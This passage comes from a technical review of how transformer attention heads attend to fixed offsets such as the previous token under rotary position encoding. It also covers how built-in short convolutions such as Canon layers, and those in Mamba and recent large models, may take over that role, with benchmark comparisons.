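A head can ignore content only if its queries and keys are nearly the same for all tokens, as in the construction. Cheng and colleagues tested this by collecting a head's query vectors into one matrix and its key vectors into another. A matrix has rank one if all its vectors are multiples of a single vector. They measured how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along the most important direction, which is 100% for rank one. In each model, the share for either the queries or the keys averaged more than 90% over the fixed-offset heads and was lower for other heads.

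The researchers conclude that RoPE almost alone determines the differences in these heads' attention. This is plausible, but the measurements don't fully establish it. If only the keys are constant, the heights and phases of the waves can still change with the query, so the current token would influence which offset the head prefers, as in a dynamic convolution. If only the queries are constant, each source token can still raise or lower its own logit. A fixed kernel requires both to be nearly constant. Even when the common part has a 90% share, the deviations are about a third as long as it is, which could noticeably affect the logits.

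In the first layers of Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B, different tokens can produce nearly the same query because their vectors all have a component in a common direction. The query and key matrices of fixed-offset heads amplify this component much more than the rest. It carries no information about which token is present, so it acts as a constant that RoPE rotates. The common direction is very consistent in Gemma-7B and somewhat less so in Llama3-8B. Cheng and colleagues attribute the effect in Qwen2.5-7B to large learned bias vectors, which the model adds to every query and key regardless of the token.

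They also tested which frequencies the heads depend on. They divided the pairs into fast, medium and slow thirds and left six pairs in one third unrotated, so those pairs no longer varied with distance. Disabling fast pairs lowered the scores in all three models, while disabling medium pairs had less effect and disabling slow pairs had the least. Because most pairs in each third remained active, the experiment shows the relative importance of the thirds but not whether a head could work without any fast pairs. The order fits the four-frequency example, where the fastest pair separates neighbouring tokens and the next one helps suppress the false match at offset 7.

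### Repeated peaks at long distances

The same survey reports heads in Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with offsets of more than 500, including one of 937 in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B. These heads score only about 0.001. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.0004 at offset 937, so a score of 0.001 is less than three times the uniform level. Some of these heads also have peaks at several long offsets, so it is doubtful that they retrieve a token from any particular distance.

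In *WavePrune*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation for some of these lines. The logit rises again when the fast pairs have made nearly whole numbers of turns, as it did at offsets 7 and 64 in the example. The paper calls the resulting lines in attention plots "ghost" sub-diagonals. It also proves that if all queries are the same and all keys are the same, infinitely many offsets have logits arbitrarily close to the maximum. Therefore, no head with a finite logit can keep nearly all its attention on one offset in an unlimited text.

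Such repetitions can be a problem at ordinary lengths if a head relies on only a few pairs. Head 20 in the first layer of Qwen3-8B is a previous-token head that uses about 7 of its 64 pairs. Du and colleagues measured its attention on 100 book excerpts of 4,096 tokens. The 95th-percentile attention weight was 15.7% for the previous token, 6.3% for the token two back and 3.9% for the current token. So even when the head attended unusually strongly to the previous token, most of its attention went to other tokens.

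WavePrune removes a pair's contribution to the logit for tokens more than one full turn away. The fastest pair then affects only the current token and the nearest six. In the four-frequency example, this would lower the sum at offset 7 from 3.78 to 2.82 and raise the previous token's attention from 76% to 98%. In the Qwen3-8B head, it removes the ghost lines and leaves the line at offset 1.

A small experiment suggests that WavePrune helps models read neighbouring tokens. Du and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with RoPE on sequences in which each number is the last three digits of the sum of the previous four. They then doubled the sequence length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. Nearby tokens kept 82.8% of their original share of attention with WavePrune and 76.7% without it, and the model also predicted the longer sequences better with WavePrune.

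The effect on finished language models was less consistent. On HELMET, a set of tasks with long inputs, WavePrune raised the score of Qwen3-8B from 35.7 to 40.0 without further training. Three other models gained between 0.5 and 1.2 points, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 38.2 to 35.2. WavePrune changed all heads at once, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from sharper previous-token heads. The results suggest that most of the tested models don't need the distant repetitions.

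### How training can set the phases

Cheng and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can find the right phases in a simplified two-layer transformer with one head per layer. Each prompt is a list of inputs, each followed by its label, and ends with an input that has no label. The labels follow a linear rule that changes from prompt to prompt. Because the inputs come from a small set, the model can answer by finding an earlier occurrence of the final input and copying the label that followed it. This is essentially the task of an induction circuit, so the first-layer head has to attend from each label to the input before it.

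According to the theorem, after the first stage of training, the first head gives at least $1 - \epsilon$ of its attention to the previous token, where $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for prompts of length $N$. In the second stage, the other head learns to match inputs more precisely, and the prediction error becomes small.

The proof relies on two main assumptions. The first is that all token vectors share a common part, which the first head's queries and keys read exclusively, so content can't affect its attention. The second concerns the frequencies that act on this common part. The sum of their cosines has to form a sharp spike at zero and be nearly constant at all other distances up to $N$:

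$$\sum_r \cos(\theta_r\, x) \approx \begin{cases} C_1 + C_2 & \text{if } x = 0 \\ C_2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This condition excludes ghost peaks within the prompt. It is compatible with the proof by Du and colleagues because it applies only up to a fixed length, and the permitted error shrinks as that length grows. Cheng and colleagues found a similar spike when they added up the cosines for the frequencies that real heads use most, but they weighted all frequencies equally, which the heads do not.

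The model also has much less to learn than an ordinary transformer. Its keys, values and output matrix are fixed, and its second head can already match inputs and copy labels when training begins, so only the previous-token step is missing. This setup therefore avoids the delay that Singh and colleagues found when the parts of the circuit have to develop together. The theorem explains how training can turn the queries to the right angles once a previous-token head is useful, but not how the whole circuit develops.

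In the proof, the task determines the offset, and RoPE itself is not biased toward the previous token. If each label came three tokens after its input instead of one, the same argument would produce a head with offset 3.

### Heads without position encoding

Barbero and colleagues prove that a head without any position encoding can't reliably attend to the previous token. Their counterexample is a text with a repeated word, such as "very very" after the start token. Both copies of "very" have the same vector and therefore the same key, so the query at the second copy produces the same logit for each. The first copy therefore gets less than half of the attention. Increasing the logits doesn't change this, because both increase equally.

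This proof applies to a head whose input contains only the tokens, as in the first layer. Models without position encoding can still get information about order from the causal mask, which probably also helps GPT-2 small when its position vectors are blurred. Once a first-layer head has written this information into the residual stream, the two copies of "very" have different vectors, and a later head can distinguish them. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a proof by Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues that transformers can recover absolute position this way. They point out that Kazemnejad's proof relies on a very general theorem about what neural networks can approximate, so it guarantees only that suitable weights exist.

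The causal mask makes previous-token heads possible in later layers, while RoPE makes them possible in the first layer. This could be one reason the rotary models that Busigin and Pinter tested assembled words from tokens in fewer layers than models with learned position vectors.

Whether a language model needs fast rotations to form such heads is less certain. Barbero and colleagues trained several versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from scratch, applying RoPE to all, some or none of the pairs. The table shows each version's perplexity on Wikipedia and on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers.

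| Pairs that RoPE rotates | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All except the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| All except the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |

The model without RoPE predicted clearly but not drastically worse. Removing the rotation from the fastest quarter of pairs made almost no difference, even though Gemma 7B's positional heads rely on these pairs. The remaining pairs have frequencies of 0.1 or lower, and a pair at 0.1 separates the previous token from its neighbours only about one ninetieth as much as a pair at 1. A head would need much larger logits or help from earlier layers to compensate. These versions were not checked for previous-token heads, so it is unknown whether the model formed them another way or worked without them.

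### A kernel with adjustable phases

If a head's queries and keys are constant, its attention weights depend only on offset, apart from the number of visible tokens. Its positional kernel is then

$$\kappa(d) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} \sum_r g_r \cos(\theta_r\, d + \varphi_r)\right)$$

RoPE fixes the frequencies of the waves, and training determines their heights and phases. A convolution can learn each tap separately, and T5 can learn a separate bias for each short distance. A rotary head has to build its preferences for all distances from the same waves, so a head that peaks at one offset can also peak at others further away.

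A rotary head can turn the query back by a fractional number of steps. In the example with four fast pairs, turning it back by 1.5 steps would split the attention evenly between offsets 1 and 2, while 1.25 steps would still give the previous token more than 99% of the attention. Training can therefore shift the peak gradually from one offset to another, and small phase errors have little effect.

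RoPE guarantees that a given query and key have the same logit at the same distance anywhere in the text, whereas the GPT-2 heads have to learn this from absolute positions. Heads that attend to particular words also use RoPE, so RoPE alone doesn't make a head ignore content. Whether a rotary head acts as a fixed filter depends on how similar training makes its queries and keys across tokens, and on how far the logit at the chosen offset exceeds the logits at all others.

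## 2021–2026: language models with a convolution built in

A head with rotary position encoding has to align many waves at offset 1 to attend to the previous token, while a convolution needs only one nonzero tap. If fixed-offset heads act as convolutions, a model with a built-in convolution should need them less and might learn faster. Early experiments with smeared keys supported this in models with one or two layers. Developers have since added short convolutions to language models with billions of parameters.

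### Convolutions in Primer, H3 and Mamba

Primer, a transformer variant from 2021, applies a short causal convolution to the queries, keys and values in its attention layers. H3 (2022) and Mamba (2023) use a similar convolution in recurrent models, which process text one token at a time and keep a fixed-size memory instead of attending to earlier tokens.

Gated linear attention (GLA) is one of the simplest recurrent designs, and its formula makes it easy to see why a convolution helps. Its memory is a matrix $S$. For each token, the model adds the product of a value and a key to this matrix, and it reads the matrix with a query:

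$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad S_t\, q_t = \sum_{j \le t} (k_j \cdot q_t)\, v_j$$

This leaves out a factor that gradually weakens old entries. In the first layer, $k_j$ and $v_j$ both come from the token at position $j$. In "green tea or green", a query from the last "green" can therefore retrieve only information about "green". If a convolution shifts the keys by one position, the sum becomes

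$$\sum_{j \le t} (k_{j-1} \cdot q_t)\, v_j$$

and the same query retrieves "tea". A single layer can then do what the induction circuit does with two.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reported that on one task, predicting a name, a convolution in Mamba shifts names by one position, as a previous-token head would. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) removed the convolution from Mamba2, Mamba's successor. Mamba2's performance fell to roughly that of GLA without a convolution, both on artificial tasks and after training on ordinary text. Allen-Zhu concludes that the convolution contributes more to Mamba2 than the model's recurrent memory design does.

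Gated DeltaNet (GDN), a more elaborate relative of GLA, depends less on its convolution. Without it, the model failed at artificial arithmetic and grammar tasks but retrieved information from its input about as well as before. A recurrent model can therefore get some local information in other ways, just as GPT-2 small can locate the previous token without precise position vectors.

### Canon layers

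These earlier designs put the convolution inside the attention or recurrent layer. Allen-Zhu proposes a more general component called a Canon layer, named after the musical form in which a melody returns after a delay. For vectors $h_t$ with $m$ coordinates, it adds up weighted copies of the current vector and the three before it:

$$h'_t = \sum_{d=0}^{3} w_d \odot h_{t-d}$$

Each $w_d$ is a list of $m$ learned numbers, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists coordinate by coordinate. Zeros replace missing tokens at the start of a text. The recommended version also adds the original $h_t$ to the result, which is equivalent to adding 1 to every number in $w_0$. Training was slower and less stable without this addition.

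A transformer layer has four places for such a convolution. The table gives their sizes in an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers.

| Name | What it convolves | Coordinates | Weights per transformer layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canon-A | Input to attention | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Canon-B | Queries, keys and values | 6,144 | 24,576 |
| Canon-C | Input to the MLP | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Canon-D | Values inside the MLP, before its nonlinear step | 28,672 | 114,688 |

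Canon layers at all four places add 5.5 million weights in total, or 0.07% of the model. Primer's convolutions correspond roughly to Canon-B without the added $h_t$. In Part 4.1, this arrangement did much worse than Canon layers at all four places, and also worse than those at A, C and D alone. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on placing the convolution next to attention.

### How a Canon layer differs from a head

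Each tap of a Canon layer's kernel is a diagonal matrix with the entries of $w_d$ on its diagonal. It can pass on every coordinate of an earlier vector, but it can't move information between coordinates. An attention head's value-output matrix can move information anywhere in the residual stream, but it passes on only 64 directions in GPT-2 small, and the head uses the same matrix at every offset.

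The head also needs many more weights than a Canon layer. In GPT-2 small, the value and output matrices of one head contain 98,304 weights, not counting its query and key matrices. A Canon layer of the same width has 3,072 weights and covers four offsets.

A Canon layer at position C can supply everything the "New York" detector needs, so no head has to attend to the previous token. The total weight is 1 at offset 1 for the "New" coordinate, 1 at offset 0 for the "York" coordinate, and 0 everywhere else. An MLP neuron then adds the two coordinates and subtracts 1.

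This works only because different coordinates have different weights. If all coordinates shared one weight per offset, such as 1 for the current token and 0.4 for the previous one, the layer would recognise order as poorly as a single head that spreads its attention over two offsets. Allen-Zhu reports that sharing weights in this way can make a model worse.

Random weights, on the other hand, work well. Part 4.1 includes a version in which the numbers $w_d$ keep their random starting values throughout training, and it still clearly outperforms an ordinary transformer on the artificial tasks. A token's vector usually spreads its information over hundreds of coordinates. If a neuron has input weights $u$, its response to the previous token is

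$$u \cdot (w_1 \odot h_{t-1}) = (u \odot w_1) \cdot h_{t-1}$$

The neuron therefore effectively applies the weights $u \odot w_1$ to the previous token and different weights to the current token. Each offset has its own pattern of random numbers, and training can set $u$ so that the neuron responds to a particular order of tokens.

This is similar to the translation models with hard-coded attention, where the rest of the model learned to use windows that training couldn't change. It differs from the curve detectors in InceptionV1, whose kernels are readable because training shaped their weights into pictures of curves. The weights of a random Canon layer depict nothing, so the pattern a neuron detects would appear only when those weights are combined with the neuron's own.

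### Results on artificial tasks

The simplest test in Part 4.1 requires a model to copy a random sequence of 500 tokens. A one-layer transformer needed vectors of at least 128 coordinates, but 16 were enough for a one-layer transformer with Canon layers or a two-layer transformer without them. This agrees with the result for smeared keys, since the convolution again replaces the first step of the induction circuit.

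Allen-Zhu tested whether the benefit extends to five harder tasks by training small transformers, most with 8 or 12 layers, separately on each task. The models had to answer without writing down intermediate steps.

One task, Depo, measures how many steps a model can follow in a chain. The input is a shuffled list of pairs, each linking an item to its successor, and the model has to find the item $k$ steps after a given one. After training on questions with up to eight steps, a transformer with RoPE had almost zero accuracy even at four steps. The same model with Canon layers answered more than half of the eight-step questions correctly.

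In a harder version, each item's name is five to seven tokens long, so a pair takes up 10 to 14. The transformer with RoPE failed completely, but with Canon layers it reached high accuracy at 16 steps. Each Canon layer extends the reach by three tokens, so one layer can't span a whole pair, but several in a row can.

In a second task, Brevo, the model receives a list of dependencies between items and must list everything one particular item depends on, in a valid order. The table shows the share of fully correct answers.

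| Model | 70 items, without Canon | 70 items, with Canon | 110 items, without Canon | 110 items, with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, 512 coordinates | 42% | 84% | 12% | 26% |
| 8 layers, 768 coordinates | 64% | 88% | 10% | 45% |
| 12 layers, 512 coordinates | 89% | 90% | 40% | 54% |
| 12 layers, 768 coordinates | 92% | 92% | 53% | 65% |

With 70 items, the convolutions helped the 8-layer models a lot and the 12-layer models hardly at all. This would make sense if the 8-layer models had too few layers and the convolutions freed some of those layers from moving information between neighbouring tokens.

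The gains on the remaining tasks were smaller. Canon layers increased the number of facts a model could store per parameter by 10–15% when it saw each fact only 100 times. They also let it evaluate arithmetic expressions that were about 30% longer and helped it learn artificial grammars better.

Saving one attention layer can't easily explain the results on Depo. In some runs, models with and without Canon layers learned one-step questions equally fast and differed only on longer chains. Adding Canon layers to only the first transformer layer gave a small fraction of the full benefit. So the convolutions do more than join the pieces of a name at the start of processing.

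Allen-Zhu attributes the rest to the way deep models learn. To answer a three-step question, a model has to prepare information that two-step questions never required, and it has to do so at earlier tokens and in lower layers. The training signal for the harder question has to reach those tokens and layers, and convolutions give it a direct path back through the text. The learning curves are compatible with this explanation but don't test it directly.

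There may also be a simpler reason why convolutions in the first layer alone are not enough. Canon-A and Canon-C only change the input to the next attention layer or MLP, whereas a previous-token head writes into the residual stream. Unless that next component writes the information about neighbours into the residual stream, later layers have to collect it again. Later layers can also collect information about context, which a convolution in the first layer couldn't supply. Saanum and colleagues found a previous-token head in layer 13 of a Qwen model that carries such information as well as the token's identity.

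The artificial tasks measure how quickly a model learns from a fixed amount of data. Allen-Zhu expects an ordinary transformer could reach similar accuracy on Depo with unlimited training. Failure on these tasks therefore doesn't mean attention heads cannot do what the convolutions do.

### Less need for position encoding

Part 4.1 also tested transformers without position encoding, which had almost zero accuracy on most of the artificial tasks. With Canon layers, they did about as well as models that had both Canon layers and RoPE, and slightly better on Depo. They remained weaker on artificial grammars, which require a model to keep track of positions across long sequences.

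Canon layers also helped more than ALiBi, and more than a stricter scheme that prevents some heads from attending beyond a fixed distance. Both schemes bias heads toward nearby tokens, but ALiBi can't by itself select a particular offset. A Canon layer treats each of its four offsets differently from the start.

The best results came from combining Canon layers with RoPE on only a quarter of the coordinates. Allen-Zhu takes this as a sign that attention normally uses much of RoPE to find nearby tokens, and that convolutions can do this instead. The explanation fits Barbero and colleagues' finding that the previous-token head in Gemma 7B relies on RoPE's fastest rotations.

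However, good results with less RoPE are weak evidence on their own. Barbero and colleagues also removed the rotation from a quarter of the pairs in models without added convolutions, and those models predicted text about as well as before. The results from models with no position encoding are stronger evidence, because accuracy rose from almost nothing to the level of models with RoPE. But that experiment measured only accuracy, not whether heads that had previously attended to neighbouring tokens now did something else.

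### From 1.3 to 8 billion parameters

The benefit was at first hard to see on ordinary text. Part 4.1 trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and transformers with RoPE scored about the same with and without Canon layers. Some benchmark scores changed by up to four points when only the random starting conditions changed, so a gain of one or two points would have gone undetected.

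Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, repeated the comparison with at least ten times as many tokens and better data. The study includes 64 training runs, 16 with transformers and 48 with recurrent models. The study compares a standard Llama-type transformer with a version that has Canon layers in all four places. The table gives the better result of two learning rates. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving. The average covers 13 tests of knowledge and common sense, including MMLU.

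| Parameters and training tokens | MMLU, standard | MMLU, with Canon | Average, standard | Average, with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 44.5 | 47.0 | 57.7 | 58.9 |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 45.5 | 46.8 | 57.7 | 58.7 |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 53.2 | 56.1 | 62.3 | 63.8 |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 60.6 | 62.4 | 66.9 | 67.7 |

The differences are modest but consistent. In all four settings, even the worse run with Canon layers had a higher average than the better run without them. MMLU scores varied by two or three points from one checkpoint to the next, so the 1.8-point difference at 8 billion parameters would be weak evidence if it came from a single measurement.

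For this reason, Allen-Zhu also compared the scores throughout training. The 8-billion-parameter model with Canon layers reached the standard model's final MMLU score after 27.7% fewer tokens, which Allen-Zhu rounds to about 30%. Smoothing the curve differently or slightly changing the target score gave estimates between 25.5% and 33.9%. The reduction was 25.5% at 1.3 billion parameters and 32.0% at 3 billion, so it showed no sign of disappearing in larger models.

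The saving in computing time is smaller than the saving in tokens because the convolutions take time to run. The original implementation made each training step about 13% slower, so training on 30% fewer tokens takes roughly 20% less time. A later implementation reduced the slowdown to 2.1–3.3% in tests on a different model.

### How much of the gain comes from the convolution

The two kinds of transformer also differ in their position encoding. The standard model applies RoPE to all coordinates of its queries and keys, while the model with Canon layers applies it to only a quarter, so the gains in the table reflect both changes. According to Part 4.1, applying RoPE to a quarter of the coordinates works better than applying it to all of them once Canon layers are present, so adding only the convolutions would probably have helped less.

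This matters most for finding information in longer texts. Part 4.2 tests whether a model can recall one of five people's birth years from a text that also contains 4,000 tokens of unrelated material. At 1.3 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 39.8% to 93.1% with the new design. The convolutions may account for only part of this improvement, because Part 4.1 found that using less RoPE helps with longer texts.

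The recurrent models allow a cleaner comparison because they have no separate position encoding. They already had a convolution at the Canon-B position, and Allen-Zhu added Canon layers at the other three. The table shows how their MMLU scores changed; the GLA and GDN models are improved versions.

| Model | 1.3 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLA | 44.8 to 50.6 | 53.7 to 56.9 | 61.3 to 63.0 |
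| GDN | 47.2 to 50.2 | 56.5 to 58.2 | 63.1 to 64.0 |
| Mamba2 | 45.4 to 43.1 | 53.5 to 55.7 | 61.6 to 61.6 |

GLA and GDN improved at every size without a change to position encoding, so convolutions can help on their own. Mamba2 improved less consistently and got worse at the smallest size. GLA gained the most, and its average over the 13 tests nearly caught up with GDN's. Allen-Zhu infers that the more elaborate memories of GDN and Mamba2 mainly provide information about nearby tokens, which GLA gets from convolutions with less computation. Similar benchmark scores don't prove that the mechanisms do the same thing, but GDN's smaller gain is what we would expect if they overlap.

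Convolutions did not make up for the lack of attention when a model had to search its input. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text in the birth-year test, the best 8-billion-parameter recurrent model answered 68.2% of questions correctly, while both transformers scored above 97%. Similarly, in the translation experiments, fixed windows could replace self-attention but not the cross-attention that searched the source sentence.

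The same researcher designed Canon layers and ran both studies, so independent replications would be valuable. The code and all 16 trained transformers from Part 4.2 are public, which makes the results easier to check.

### Inkling and Marin

Two much larger open models from 2026, Inkling and Marin 535B-A23B, also contain short convolutions. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, reports that Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling, its first open model, on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token.

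According to Allen-Zhu, Inkling applies convolutions to keys and values, and Marin applies them to keys. Both models also convolve the outputs of the attention layers and MLPs before adding them to the residual stream, whereas Canon-A and Canon-C convolve the inputs. Convolving the outputs adds information about neighbouring tokens directly to the residual stream, so later layers can read it as they can the output of a previous-token head.

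The convolved keys are a more flexible form of smeared keys, which have only one learned number per head. If the convolutions in Inkling and Marin have separate weights for each coordinate, as in a Canon layer, some coordinates of a key can encode the current token while others encode the previous one. An induction head could use the previous-token coordinates to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

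Inkling also replaces RoPE with a learned bias based on relative position, according to Raschka's notes on its architecture. If this bias works like the one in T5, a head can learn a large value for offset 1 and attend to the previous token without using rotations. Inkling would then have two simple ways to read a fixed offset, a convolution and a position bias. That developers include convolutions in such expensive models suggests they consider them worthwhile, but doesn't show how much attention the convolutions replace.

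### Whether previous-token heads still form

If convolutions take over the function of fixed-offset heads, models with convolutions should form fewer of those heads. Part 4.1 leaves out interpretability analysis, and Part 4.2 compares models by their losses and test scores. A model with convolutions could score better whether it has no previous-token heads or keeps them and uses the convolutions for something else.

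The public transformers from Part 4.2 could be used to test directly whether convolutions replace fixed-offset heads. Researchers could run each pair of models on random tokens, as Cheng and colleagues did with Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and compare how many heads prefer a fixed offset. A lower number in the models with Canon layers would support the idea but wouldn't be conclusive, because these models also use less RoPE, which could make fixed-offset heads harder to form.

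Attention patterns are also harder to interpret in these models. With Canon-B, the value at each position already contains information from the three tokens before it. Let $u_d$ be the convolution's weights for the values at offset $d$, including the added original vector. A head that attends only to the current token then computes

$$h_t = \sum_{d=0}^{3} W_O\, \mathrm{diag}(u_d)\, W_V\, x_{t-d}$$

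where $x$ is the input to the attention layer and $\mathrm{diag}(u_d)$ is the matrix with the numbers $u_d$ on its diagonal. This is a convolution of width 4 with a different matrix for each offset, which a single head in an ordinary transformer can't compute.

In a plot of attention weights, this head would appear to read only the current token, but it could still deliver information from the previous token or a combination of all four tokens. Researchers would therefore have to trace what each head writes into the residual stream, as well as where it attends, to find out whether previous-token heads have disappeared.
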